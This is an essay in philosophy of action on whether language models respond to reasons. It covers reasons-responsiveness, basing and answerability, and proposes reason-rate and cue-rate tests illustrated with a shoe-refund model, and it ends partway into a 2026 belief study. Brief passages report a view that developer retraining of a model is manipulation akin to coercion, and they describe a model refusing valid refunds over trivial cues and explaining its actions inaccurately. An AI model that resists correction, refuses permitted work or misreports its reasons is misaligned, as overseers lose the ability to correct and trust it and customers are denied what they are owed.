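# Do language models respond to reasons? Accounts of rational agency and the evidence

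## What is it to respond to a reason?

For philosophers of action and knowledge, a reason is a consideration that counts in favour of believing or doing something. Dark clouds are a reason to expect rain, and the coming rain is a reason to carry an umbrella. Reasons-responsiveness is the capacity to recognise such considerations and to believe or act differently when they differ. Some philosophers think that rationality is this capacity, and others think that being responsible for one's actions requires it. The question of who has the capacity used to concern adults, children and perhaps the cleverer animals. It now also concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which write advice, proofs and arguments that read as though someone had weighed the considerations.

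*Against Coercion* (2026), which treats AI alignment as a kind of social contract, claims that current models arguably already respond to reasons to some extent. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that reasons guide models' outputs. Both arguments are philosophical, and experiments can bear on them only once it is clear what responding to a reason would look like.

### Reasons, motives and mere causes

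A commuter reads that rain is likely in the afternoon and takes her umbrella. Her neighbour hasn't seen a forecast but takes his because he does so every morning. The likely rain is a *normative reason* for both of them, meaning that it counts in favour of taking an umbrella. Only the commuter acted in light of it, so it is a *motivating reason* only for her. The neighbour's habit is a mere cause, because it explains what he did but he did not treat it as counting in favour of taking an umbrella. Their behaviour looks the same that morning, but on a day with a dry forecast she leaves her umbrella at home and he still takes his.

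Motivating reasons can be bad ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity is his motivating reason, and the fact that he believes in it explains the killing, but she is innocent and nothing favours what he does. The entry also describes a chancellor who taxes sugary drinks. Lowering child obesity would be a good reason for the tax, but a corrupt chancellor might introduce the same right policy for the wrong reason, that her husband's low-sugar drinks company will profit.

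Some dispositions also involve no reason of the agent's own. In an example adapted from the philosopher Warren Quinn, someone turns on a radio simply because they are disposed to, and sees nothing in favor of doing it. This person does not seem to act for a reason, however regular the disposition is.

A person can do what the reasons recommend without responding to them. Safaei (2024), in *Rationality and Responding to Normative Reasons*, illustrates this with Kant's shopkeeper, who charges fair prices only because a reputation for fairness is good for trade. Even someone with a good motive may fall short. In an example from the philosopher Paulina Sliwa, Jean drives a friend to an important meeting because the friend missed the bus and would be very embarrassed to arrive late. But if Jean would not notice a weightier reason against giving the lift on another day, she is right today partly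 by accident. Safaei therefore follows the philosopher Errol Lord in treating responding to a reason as the exercise of a competence. This competence is know-how in using the consideration, and it disposes a person to get things right.

This competence does not require the concept of a reason. Safaei points out that most children respond to reasons although they lack the concept. *Against Coercion* instead describes reasons-responsiveness as a capacity to think and plan explicitly in terms of reasons, citing the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. The competence view is probably more useful for language models, because they produce talk about reasons so easily that it is weak evidence of responding to them. To show the competence, a model has to respond to reasons across many cases.

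### Belief, action and coherence

Reasons for belief bear on whether something is true, while reasons for action bear on whether something is worth doing. The forecast is a reason to believe that it will rain, and the prospect of getting soaked is a reason to take the umbrella. A fact can be one kind of reason without being the other. For example, a customer's annoyance may be a reason to soften a reply to him, but it is not evidence that the reply was false. Many questions that people put to a language model have a correct answer, and the reasons that matter in answering them are mostly reasons for belief, such as the premises of an argument, the rules of a game, or the facts in a document.

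Whether someone responds correctly to reasons also depends on whether we judge them by the facts, their beliefs or their evidence. Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, discuss an old example in which someone believes that a glass of petrol is gin and tonic. In one version, a barman has served it in answer to an order for gin and tonic, and it looks and smells right. In the other, it stands in a mechanic's garage and smells of petrol. In both, the facts favour leaving the glass alone and the person's beliefs favour drinking. Only the evidence differs, and the ordinary verdict follows it, since we judge drinking reasonable in the bar and unreasonable in the garage. A fair test of a person or a model therefore makes the relevant considerations available to the subject.

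Fogal and Worsnip distinguish substantive rationality, which is being reasonable, from structural rationality, which is being coherent. In their example, Tom believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly, but he also believes that he cannot fly, perhaps because he has tried and failed several times. His brother Tim believes that he is Superman, that Superman can fly, and that he can fly. Tim's beliefs are more coherent than Tom's but fit the evidence less well. Fogal and Worsnip conclude that there are two kinds of rationality and that coherence does not consist in responding to reasons of any sort.

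The philosopher John Broome has argued that rationality consists only of coherence, while others think it consists only of responding to reasons. Safaei argues against the second view. Someone's reasons might permit her to believe that she ought to do something and also permit her not to intend to do it, but the combination would still seem irrational to most people.

Whoever is right about the word, coherence and responsiveness to reasons can occur separately, so they need different tests. A model that gives the same answer to twenty rewordings of a question has shown coherence, but it may be coherent in the way that Tim is. An experimenter has to change the reasons to learn whether the model responds to them.

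### Basing

Two students have done equally well in their papers and exams, and both believe that they will get an A. Anna believes it because of her marks, and Barry because he hopes it is true. Ye uses this example in *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing* to show that having good evidence is not enough, since both students have it but only Anna's belief rests on it. Philosophers call the relation between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it *basing*. A belief can be based on a bad reason. In *Epistemic Reasons II*, Bobby expects to meet an old friend again because a fortune cookie told him so. Jessie has some groundless beliefs that were caused by a brain lesion, and she holds them for no reason.

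Most accounts of basing say that the reason must cause the belief. That cannot be the whole story. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* quotes a case from Alvin Plantinga, in which a man suddenly sees Sylvia, drops his tea in surprise, scalds his leg and comes to believe that his leg hurts. His belief that he sees Sylvia is among the causes of his belief about the leg, but it is no part of his grounds. Kevin McCain's answer is to define a basis by what would happen if someone intervened on it. Roughly, a belief rests on a set of reasons if two conditions hold:

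- each reason is a direct cause of the belief, so that (setting redundant causes aside) a change in the reason would change the belief without any detour through spilt tea;
- the reasons would keep the belief in place by themselves if every other direct cause were absent.

*Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) describes a similar, dispositional account, in which a belief is based on a reason if the believer is disposed to revise or give up the belief when they lose that reason.

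Both accounts suggest testing whether a belief is based on a reason by removing the reason and seeing whether the belief goes too. A known weakness of this test is that a belief with two sufficient grounds survives the loss of either, so an unchanged answer does not prove that the missing reason played no part. Similarly, a table with four corner legs and one in the middle stays up without the middle leg, even though the middle leg could hold it up alone. McCain's second condition addresses this problem by removing the other supports as well.

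Keith Lehrer proposed a counterexample in which a superstitious lawyer believes, because of a card reading, that his client is innocent of one of a series of murders. The lawyer then finds a sound but complicated argument for the same conclusion. The argument alone would not have convinced him, because he wants to blame one person for all the murders. Lehrer thought that the argument still gives the lawyer knowledge. If so, a reason can support a belief without causing it, and an intervention would not detect that support. Alvin Goldman found this unconvincing, and he seems right, because if the argument makes no difference to what the lawyer believes, the belief looks like luck.

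*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies the idea to language models and claims that their outputs systematically lack proper basing. It cites two kinds of mismatch as evidence: models sometimes act correctly but explain the action wrongly, and sometimes diagnose a problem correctly but fail to fix it. This is evidence that the explanation was not the basis of the action. It does not show that the action had no good basis, since the model may have used a relevant consideration that the explanation left out.

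### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network, which uses a large number of numerical weights to turn an input into an output. Its input is a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. As Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, the network computes a probability for every token that might come next, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). After "To be or not to", for example, "be" might get the highest probability. In a stage called pretraining, developers have the network make these predictions over text and code that often runs to trillions of words, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

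The user's question and any accompanying instructions and documents make up the *prompt*. The program picks a next token, adds it to the sequence, feeds the longer sequence back in and repeats. It commonly picks by *sampling*, a random draw weighted toward likelier tokens, so the same prompt can yield a different answer each time. A single answer is therefore weak evidence about a model, so careful experimenters count how often each answer comes up.

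A network fresh from pretraining continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then fine-tune it, or train it further, on examples of good replies and on people's rankings of its own replies. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model's attempts are scored and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. At this stage, the most advanced models learn to write a *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, which is step-by-step text before the final answer. The model predicts the answer from a sequence that includes the trace, but this alone does not show that the answer depends on the steps in the trace.

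Building a system to predict tokens does not rule out its responding to reasons. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that such a system only predicts tokens and so cannot respond to reasons. People who make this inference overlook the later training and mistake the objective that shaped the system for a full description of what it does. To learn which considerations affect the system's predictions, we have to examine the trained network.

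Whether a language model has beliefs is also disputed. On a demanding view of inference such as Paul Boghossian's, a reasoner must take her premises to justify her conclusion, and a system without beliefs cannot do that. A test of whether a model responds to reasons doesn't have to assume that the model has beliefs, because it requires only an answer that can change and a consideration that ought to change it.

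### Telling a reason from a cue

A *superficial cue* is a feature of the input that affects the answer without bearing on what the answer should be. Reliance on a useful cue is hard to notice because the cue accompanies the reason most of the time. For example, English verbs agree with their subjects, and the subject is often also the noun nearest to the verb, so a model that relied on the nearest noun would get many sentences right. Linguists separate the two with sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet …", where the subject is plural and the nearest noun is singular.

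| Opening of the sentence | Verb that agrees with the subject | Verb that agrees with the nearest noun |
|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | is | is |
| The keys to the cabinets | are | are |
| The keys to the cabinet | are | is |
| The key to the cabinets | is | are |

Sentences like those in the first two rows cannot show what the model uses to choose the verb, however many it completes correctly. Rows three and four can, because there the subject and the nearest noun call for different verbs. Millière and Buckner report that modern models do well on tests of this kind, and they describe two stricter checks. In the first, models trained only on sentences with the subject and verb side by side could still get agreement right when the two were far apart. In the second, researchers erased the information about grammatical number from a model's internal activations, and it made more agreement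 errors, which is good evidence that it had been using that information. Agreement is a very simple kind of reason, but the same test design can be used for arguments, documents and moral questions.

This method can produce both false positives and false negatives. Experimenters can separate the reason only from the cues they have thought of, so a model that passes may be relying on a cue they missed. A model that fails may be able to respond to the reason but go wrong because of some incidental feature of the task, just as a person who knows a grammatical rule may still break it in a long sentence.

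### Consciousness and blame

None of this requires a view on whether models are conscious. A system is conscious if it has experiences, and comparing its answers across altered prompts does not measure that. Millière and Buckner allow that some systems built on language models may have a limited form of agency, but add that this would not make them conscious. Responsiveness to reasons is plausibly part of moral responsibility, since whether people act for the right reasons often affects how much credit they deserve, but many philosophers require more. Keshet requires an agent that owns its actions and stands behind its commitments, and *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes an ongoing disagreement over whether moral agency requires consciousness. A model could respond well to reasons and still not be an appropriate target for blame, much as a bright ten-year-old responds to reasons but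 bears only part of the responsibility an adult would.

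## What must an agent be able to do to count as reasons-responsive?

The most exact account of responsiveness to reasons comes from the debate about free will. Determinism is the thesis that the distant past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. If it is true, people can never act otherwise than they do, and it is hard to see how they could be responsible for their actions. Compatibilists think people can be free or responsible even if determinism is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) explains that some of them argue that a person could still have done otherwise, and others deny that responsibility requires that ability.

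John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza took the second view in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. They wanted to know when people are responsible for their actions, a broader question than when people respond to reasons. But their answer includes a definition of responsiveness precise enough to test, and writers on language models have borrowed it.

### Control without the power to do otherwise

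Earlier compatibilists proposed that someone could have done otherwise if she would have done otherwise had she wanted to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. Danielle is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father offers her a choice between a blond puppy and a black one, and she happily takes the black one. If she had wanted the blond puppy, she would have picked it up, so the proposal implies that she could have. But she could not have wanted it, so choosing it was not open to her.

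Harry Frankfurt argued that responsibility doesn't require the power to do otherwise. In *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, Coates and Swenson (2012) describe a case modelled on his, in which two people commit murder through identical causal chains. A neuroscientist is secretly watching one of them and will force her to go through with it if she wavers. She never wavers, so he does nothing. Only the other murderer could have avoided the murder, but the two seem equally to blame.

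Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, calls the power to do otherwise *regulative control*. He thinks responsibility requires only *guidance control*, which a person has over an action when it comes from her own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. The mechanism is the process that actually produces the action, such as ordinary practical reasoning. To test whether it responds to reasons, we consider situations in which the same kind of mechanism operates but the reasons are different. We leave out the neuroscientist, because if he had stepped in, a different mechanism would have produced the murder. These situations reveal a disposition of the actual process. Similarly, a glass is fragile even if it is packed so well that it can't break.

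This matters for language models because a model that runs without random sampling gives, at least in principle, the same output for the same input. In that sense, it could not have answered otherwise. It could still count as reasons-responsive on Fischer and Ravizza's theory, which concerns what the same process would do with a different input.

### Strong, weak and moderate responsiveness

A mechanism is *strongly* responsive if, given sufficient reason to do otherwise, the agent would recognise that reason and do otherwise. Responsibility does not require this much. Someone who stays in bed despite knowing he promised to help a friend move house has failed to act on a sufficient reason, and we still hold him responsible.

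A mechanism is *weakly* responsive if there is at least one possible situation in which the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason. Fischer first offered this as an approximation, but a single bizarre reason can satisfy it. In an example from Michael McKenna, the only reason Edwina sees for helping Edward is that he is wearing a Yankees cap. She responds to this reason, but she doesn't seem to understand why people need help. Responding to more perverse reasons, such as his having just sung a Beatles song or his smelling of garlic, would not improve her understanding.

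Fischer and Ravizza therefore settled on *moderate* responsiveness. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out its two conditions:

- **Regular receptivity:** there is a range of possible situations in which the same kind of mechanism operates and the agent recognises sufficient reasons to do otherwise. These situations form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons are moral ones.
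- **Weak reactivity:** in at least one such situation, the agent not only recognises the reason but does otherwise because of it. This reason need not be a moral one.

The requirement of a pattern rules out people who recognise reasons inconsistently. Suppose someone buys a concert ticket for $50. She would recognise a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy it, but not a price of $6 million. Unless she can explain this, she does not seem to grasp what is wrong with a high price. Fischer and Ravizza propose that an outsider who knows the person's values and beliefs should be able to make sense of the pattern. According to McKenna, the outsider's role is also to check that the person is in touch with reality, so a pattern that makes sense only by her own strange standards is not enough.

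Fischer and Ravizza require a pattern of recognising reasons but only one instance of acting on them, because they believe that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to all such reasons. If they are right, one instance shows a general ability to act on recognised reasons. They make no such claim about receptivity, since a person who can recognise one reason may be unable to recognise another.

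### Phobias, blind spots and degrees

The philosopher Alfred Mele objected with the case of Fred, whose agoraphobia is so severe that he has not left his house in ten years, despite his family's many attempts to persuade him. He misses his daughter's wedding, but he is even more afraid of fire and would have left if the house had been burning that day. Because he would have left in that one case, his mechanism is weakly reactive, so the theory implies that he is responsible for missing the wedding.

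Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, accept that Fred is responsible but say that he may not be blameworthy. To be responsible, in their sense, is to be an apt target for attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, and someone can be responsible for an action that deserves neither praise nor blame. They also think Fred differs from someone with a truly irresistible urge, because his mechanism could have responded even to the wedding. But their only grounds for this are that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any, which is what the case calls into question. Fred would leave the house if it were on fire, but that is poor evidence that he could have left for the wedding, given that nothing has got him out in ten years.

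McKenna's solution is to require reactivity in more than one situation, but in fewer than receptivity requires. He concedes that it is hard to say how many. Fischer later wrote that he could accept a stricter condition based on "spheres of responsiveness", under which reactions to remote possibilities might not be enough for responsibility. He did not specify the borders of these spheres.

We have less reason to believe of a language model than of a person that if it can act on one reason, it can act on any other it recognises. Acting on different reasons can require quite different skills. A model might recognise that a reply should be in French and write it in French, but recognise that a reply should be exactly 200 words long and write 230. Its success in acting on one reason would then be weak evidence that it can act on another.

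Todd and Tognazzini found a problem with the receptivity condition. In their example, Tony slaps you to amuse his friends. He can recognise anyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, and he sometimes refrains because of it, but inexplicably he can't recognise yours. He seems to satisfy both of Fischer and Ravizza's conditions, but it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he couldn't see. Fischer and Ravizza could reply that Tony isn't responsible because his pattern of recognition isn't understandable. But then he wouldn't be responsible for slapping another person, such as Jessica, either, even though he recognises her pain as a reason not to.

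Perhaps nobody could be like Tony, because anyone who can see one person's pain as a reason can see everyone's. Todd and Tognazzini find this attractive but reply that we can imagine a Tony who recognises every kind of reason except pain. They end by considering whether the agent must also be able to recognise the reason that is actually present. This requirement seems right, and it applies to tests of models too. A model that recognises most kinds of reason may still have missed the one that mattered in a particular case, so a good average score doesn't show that it recognised the relevant reason every time.

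Coates and Swenson argue that responsiveness and responsibility come in degrees, whereas the theory so far sets only a threshold. Marcia, who has depression, breaks a promise to pick you up at the airport because she can't get off the couch. Thomas breaks the same promise because one of his favourite movies is on television. Both would have got up for a million dollars or a fire. But Thomas would also have got up if the television had been slightly duller, whereas Marcia would have needed something drastic. Coates and Swenson conclude that an agent is more reactive the less her situation would have to differ for her to act on a sufficient reason. They judge this difference by overall similarity, for which they admit they have no formula.

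Receptivity can vary in how many reasons an agent recognises and in how intelligible the pattern of those reasons is. Coates and Swenson compare 14-year-old Alexandra with 37-year-old Davis. Both robbed a convenience store, and both would have refrained if they had learned that there were security cameras. Coates and Swenson consider Alexandra less responsible, mainly because someone her age appreciates fewer moral reasons and applies them less consistently.

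### Whose mechanism is it?

Guidance control also requires that the mechanism be the agent's own. Fischer and Ravizza discuss Judith, a peaceful woman in whom scientists have secretly implanted an extremely strong urge to hit her friend. She would resist the urge if that were the only way to save the earth from nuclear annihilation, so the implanted mechanism responds to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza still think she is not responsible for the attack, because she has not made the mechanism her own.

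An agent does this by "taking responsibility", usually in the course of growing up. Fischer lists three conditions. She must see that her choices have effects in the world, she must accept that she is a fair target for attitudes such as resentment, and her evidence must appropriately support both views. Fischer later considered dropping the second condition because of Phil, another of Mele's characters, who behaves like any responsible adult but whom philosophy has convinced that nobody is responsible for anything.

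A chatbot can say "I take responsibility for that mistake", but developers could train a model to say this regardless of what it had done. The evidence condition is therefore the important one. To meet it, a model would have to distinguish the effects of its own outputs from the effects of other causes, and revise its view of itself when the record showed that something else was to blame.

It's also unclear whether developers are in the position of Judith's scientists. *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* reports that Fischer thinks an agent can be responsible if it was deliberately designed at the start of its life, but not if it was directly manipulated later. Pretraining seems more like design, since there was no earlier agent whose values the developers overwrote. Retraining a deployed model overnight to reverse one of its commitments is more like what happened to Judith,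 at least if the model was already an agent. In *Against Coercion*, the philosopher Maria Sekatskaya similarly thinks that future digital agents could change freely if the changes grew out of their existing character, but that an overwrite imposed by developers would be manipulation.

Judith's case also shows that ownership and responsiveness are separate, since the implanted mechanism responds to reasons but isn't hers. An experimenter can therefore ask whether a model responds to reasons without first deciding whether the model owns the mechanism that responds.

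### The mechanism in a language model

The experimenter has to decide what counts as the process. When the philosopher Michael Bratman asked Fischer and Ravizza how they tell one mechanism from another, they admitted that they had no worked-out theory and said they rely on what seems natural and try to be consistent. This may be good enough for people, because we have some idea how to recognise their practical reasoning. With a language model, there are several natural choices, and they can give different results.

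Treating the weights alone as the agent is difficult because they produce nothing without an input, and the same weights can produce very different behavior under different standing instructions. If a model heeds a safety warning only when its instructions mention safety, there is no single fact about whether the weights respond to the warning.

Another option is to define the mechanism as the weights together with the whole prompt. This definition is too specific because the prompt contains the reasons. Any change in the reasons would produce a new mechanism, so no model could count as responding to anything.

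The sensible choice in between is to hold fixed the model's weights, standing instructions, sampling settings and any tools, and to vary only the description of the case. The results then apply to the model in that configuration, and someone who deploys it with other instructions can't assume that they carry over.

The reasoning trace needs similar treatment. The same model may answer at once or write out several pages first, and it's natural to count these as two mechanisms, like a person's snap judgement and her considered one. A model might respond well to reasons with a trace and badly without one. An experimenter comparing cases with a trace should have the model write one in every case but let its content vary, because a process that responds to reasons ought to write something different when the reasons are different.

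*Against Coercion* discusses whether a digital mind would belong to the hardware, the weights or the conversation, and favours the "virtual instance", the run of the model within a single chat. This may be the best candidate for an agent, because information from earlier in the conversation shapes what comes later. But each chat has only one history, so an experimenter must compare several instances of the same kind to learn what would have happened if the reasons had been different. Fischer and Ravizza's definitions allow this comparison because they refer to the same *kind* of mechanism.

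Many products also run a separate filter that blocks harmful replies. If the model refuses a harmful request without the filter intervening, the filter is like the neuroscientist in Frankfurt's example who never intervenes, and a test of the model should leave the filter out. If the filter blocks the reply, any responsiveness to reasons belongs to the product as a whole.

### Two rates

Once the mechanism is fixed, two numbers describe how it responds. The *reason rate* is the share of cases in which the answer changes as it should when a reason changes. The *cue rate* is the share of cases in which the answer changes when only a superficial cue changes:

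reason rate = (reason variants where the answer changes correctly) ÷ (all reason variants)

cue rate = (cue variants where the answer changes) ÷ (all cue variants)

An ideal model would have a reason rate of 100% and a cue rate of 0%. Each rate is of little use without the other, because a model can get a cue rate of 0% by always giving the same answer and may get a high reason rate by changing its answer at every opportunity.

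Suppose a shop uses a model to handle returns. Its policy is to refund unworn shoes bought within the last 30 days if the customer has the receipt. In the original case, the customer bought the shoes 12 days ago and meets the other conditions, and the model gives a refund. An experimenter writes 20 reason variants, each of which changes one fact so that the model should refuse. In one, the customer bought the shoes 45 days ago. She also writes 20 cue variants, which change only things like the customer's name, the spelling or the order of the facts, so the model should still give a refund.

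She runs every variant twice, in separate conversations. In one she only asks whether the policy allows a refund, which tests recognition. In the other the model has access to the payment system and has to pay or refuse, which tests action. Recognition doesn't guarantee action. In a discussion of whether AI systems could be responsible, *Beyond Personhood* (2024) stresses that even a system that represents complex moral judgements may lack "relevant control", which requires that it can act on them.

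| Variants | Model answers that the policy forbids a refund | Model refuses to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 20 in which a reason changes | 18 (90%) | 12 (60%) |
| 20 in which only a cue changes | 1 (5%) | 5 (25%) |

This model is much better at recognising reasons than at acting on them. If all 12 correct refusals are among the 18 cases in which it gave the right answer about the policy, then it acted on 12 of the 18 reasons it recognised, or 67%. On that assumption, two of its eight wrong payments were failures of receptivity and six were failures of reactivity. Explaining the policy more clearly might help with the failures of receptivity, but probably not with those of reactivity.

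The five refusals in the bottom row also make the 12 correct refusals less impressive, because a model that refuses a quarter of valid requests over a name or a misspelling probably got some of its correct refusals by luck.

If the variants are a fair sample of the cases the shop will meet, 12 out of only 20 is compatible with a true reason rate of anywhere from about 40% to 80%. Because the model's outputs are sampled randomly, the experimenter should also run every case several times, including the original. A correct answer about the policy in one conversation is only indirect evidence that the model recognised the same reason in another.

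She should also look at which variants the model got wrong. If it refuses to refund shoes bought 45 days ago and 400 days ago but refunds shoes bought 90 days ago, it resembles the concert-goer who balks at $5 million but not at $6 million. If the purchase date changes its decision only when the shoes are ten years old, it has a low degree of responsiveness, like Marcia. And if it gets every case wrong in which the customer has worn the shoes, it has a blind spot like Tony's, which the overall rate would hide.

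### Claims that models already qualify

Several writers have argued that language models already have the kind of agency that compatibilists describe. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, offers the most general framework. He thinks an AI system has free will, in a pragmatic sense, if we have good explanatory reasons to view it as an intentional agent that can choose between alternatives and control the resulting actions. This does not require random algorithms or unpredictable behaviour. Frank Martela takes a similar approach to agents that combine a language model with memory and planning. He concludes that they have "functional free will", because we cannot explain their behaviour without attributing goals and choices to them.

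List's conditions may be a good way to decide whether to treat something as an agent, but they don't measure how well it responds to reasons. The returns model could satisfy all of them, because it is natural to explain its behaviour by saying that it is trying to apply the policy and chooses between paying and refusing. It could still satisfy them if its cue rate were twice as high.

In *Moral Agency in Silico*, Porter (2024) sets four requirements for compatibilist free will: rational deliberation, consistency with internal values, responsiveness to reasons, and the detection and repair of inconsistencies. She gave language models moral dilemmas, with random sampling turned off, and introduced complications such as personal relationships and social pressure. She reports that the models changed their choices in response to new information and to inconsistencies that came to light, and takes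 this as support for a functional form of free will. Her hypothesis would have been false if their decisions had stayed the same.

Some decisions should stay the same even when details of the case change. If it is wrong to sacrifice a stranger, it doesn't usually become right because onlookers would approve. A model that changes its judgement under social pressure may be responding to a cue, while one that doesn't may be responding to the reasons. It is harder to say whether a personal relationship should change a judgement, since many people think that we owe more to our own children than to strangers. To count changes as evidence of responsiveness, an experimenter has to decide in advance which answers ought to change.

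Sekatskaya claims in *Against Coercion* that current reasoning models are weakly reasons-responsive, which she defines much as Fischer and Ravizza do. Her evidence is that models have to balance conflicting instructions. For example, assessing a friend's mediocre novel both helpfully and honestly requires working out a compromise, which she argues a fixed rule could not supply. She places current models in the middle of a spectrum of agency and thinks weak responsiveness is enough for both humans and machines.

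She is very likely right that current models pass this test. Even Keshet, who denies that reasons guide models' outputs, can accept that the outputs sometimes change when the reasons do. But Fischer treated this test as a first approximation, and Edwina passes it with her Yankees cap. The returns model would have passed if it had refused one customer for the right reason and paid the other 19.

A program that refuses one request in 20 at random, without reading any of them, fails the weak test because it never refuses *for* a reason. But it would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of refusing at least one of the 20 reason variants, so an experimenter looking for a single correct refusal could easily conclude that it had passed. Over many variants, its reason rate and its cue rate would both be about 5%.

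## Can a language model be asked to justify what it says?

When a customer asks a shop's language model why her refund request failed, it may reply that she bought the shoes 45 days ago. This looks like a justification, but whether it is one depends partly on whether the model had anything to justify, such as a belief about the refund policy. Fischer and Ravizza's theory is little help here because it tests the process behind an action. T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) starts instead with attitudes and the reasons we can ask people to give for them.

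### Why belief qualifies and hunger doesn't

Scanlon calls an attitude *judgment-sensitive* if, in a rational person, it comes and goes with the person's judgment about the reasons for it. If you believe that a meeting is at three because you read it in an email, and then notice that the email is about last week's meeting, you should stop believing it. Likewise, you should drop your intention to meet a friend at the station if you learn that her train isn't running. And if you resent a colleague for leaving your name off a report, you no longer have a reason to resent her once you find out that a software error removed it.

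Hunger, unlike the intention to eat, isn't judgment-sensitive. You can be certain that you have no reason to eat, because you've just had a large dinner, and still feel hungry.

The words "in a rational person" matter because resentment often outlasts the discovery that it was unfounded. When it does, the person's reasoning has gone wrong, which isn't true of someone who is hungry after dinner. So we can ask someone to justify her resentment, but if we ask why she is hungry, we can expect only a cause, such as a long run.

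### Smith and Hieronymi on answerability

Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, bases her account of responsibility on this idea. She thinks we are responsible for whatever it would make sense to ask us to justify, and that this covers whatever reflects our judgments about reasons. That includes most of our beliefs, desires and emotions, and even what we fail to notice. It doesn't include our height or heartbeat, since a question like "Why are you so short?" can only be a request for an explanation, not a justification.

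Smith thinks the judgment need not be conscious. Someone who sincerely believes in racial equality may still treat a stranger's race as a reason not to trust him. We can ask her to defend her distrust, even though she would deny having any such reason.

David Shoemaker objects that some attitudes are our own even though we have no reasons for them. For example, a serial killer's mother may be unable to stop caring about him even though she judges him worthless. Smith replies that a mother who gave him up at birth and never saw him again would presumably not care in the same way, so the care is probably based on their shared history. But this shows only that the history affects the care. In Plantinga's example, seeing Sylvia affected the man's belief about his leg without being a reason for it. Smith herself calls the reply unsatisfying, because she sees no rational way to settle the disagreement.

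Hieronymi (2013), in *Reflection and Responsibility*, questions whether a judgment about reasons is needed. She rejects the view, held by many philosophers, that we are responsible for our attitudes because we can reflect on them and change them. She argues that reflecting on an attitude doesn't give us control over it, and that if we must also act on ourselves to change it, we need to explain why we are responsible for that action. She proposes that to believe or intend something is to settle a question. Someone who believes that it rained last night has settled whether it rained, and we can ask what settled it for them. They can answer that the pavements were wet without having a view about what makes wet pavements good evidence.

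Smith looks for a judgment that an attitude reflects, while Hieronymi treats the attitude itself as the person's answer to a question. A model with no views about what counts as a good reason might pass Hieronymi's test, but it would fail Smith's unless we could attribute such views to it from its behaviour.

Hieronymi also argued, in *Controlling Attitudes* (2004), that nobody can believe at will. If someone offers you £1,000 to believe that it rained, the money has no bearing on whether it did, so it can't settle the question for you. You could go to a hypnotist, but then you would be managing your belief rather than answering the question. Similarly, retraining a language model looks like hypnosis, while giving it evidence in a conversation looks like asking it to reconsider.

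Both accounts apply to more than blame. In *Deep Responsibility*, Smith extends answerability to non-moral matters, including a person's reasoning. It can therefore make sense to ask for the reasons behind a proof or a medical opinion even when nobody has done anything wrong.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), goes further and requires no judgment at all. He thinks people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against it. A careful lorry driver who hits a child through bad luck must still answer to the parents. Kiener applies this to the people who build, test and use AI systems. If he is right, a customer harmed by a chatbot can demand an answer from the company, whatever is true of the chatbot. But that answer would not show that the chatbot had reasons of its own.

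### What a model would need

Suppose a model tells a cat owner that a certain fern is harmless to cats, citing a veterinary report. Asking the model for its reasons, in the way Scanlon and Smith have in mind, makes sense only if the model has an attitude that lasts beyond one reply and a judgment about the reasons for that attitude, and the judgment can change the attitude.

If the attitude lasts, the model's other answers should fit it. If someone asks in a new conversation whether the fern is a good present for a person with a kitten, the model should not warn against it. People don't always meet this standard. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* describes people who sincerely endorse a claim but whose decisions and spontaneous remarks suggest they don't believe it. The paper treats these as "in-between" cases, where it is not quite right to say either that the person has the belief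 or that she lacks it. We should expect such cases in models too, and one confident answer can't rule them out.

The judgment about reasons would be that the veterinary report supports the claim that the fern is harmless. Hieronymi's account would not require the model to make this judgment separately, but the report would still have to help settle whether the claim is true.

The owner could test the link by pointing out that the report is about a different fern. A model with the link would then withdraw the claim and stop recommending the plant, unless it had other evidence. Without the link, it might agree that the report was irrelevant but recommend the plant again two messages later.

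One relapse would not prove that the link is missing. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, points out that people can be committed to a norm they sometimes break. On the account he cites, they must accept criticism and be prepared to do better. A model that apologises meets this condition only if the criticism also changes what it does next.

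Finding beliefs inside the network might settle these questions, but Fleig-Goldstein doubts that researchers will manage this soon. He cites evidence that programs trained to detect, from a model's internal activity, whether the model takes a statement to be true can fail when the statement is simply negated. For now, the best evidence about a model's attitudes may be how well its answers fit together.

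### Sixteen answers and one belief

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a model's answers fit a single degree of belief. They used 500 cases for each of three tasks. In the first, the model judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify a secret enemy, and judged whether a particular player was the werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

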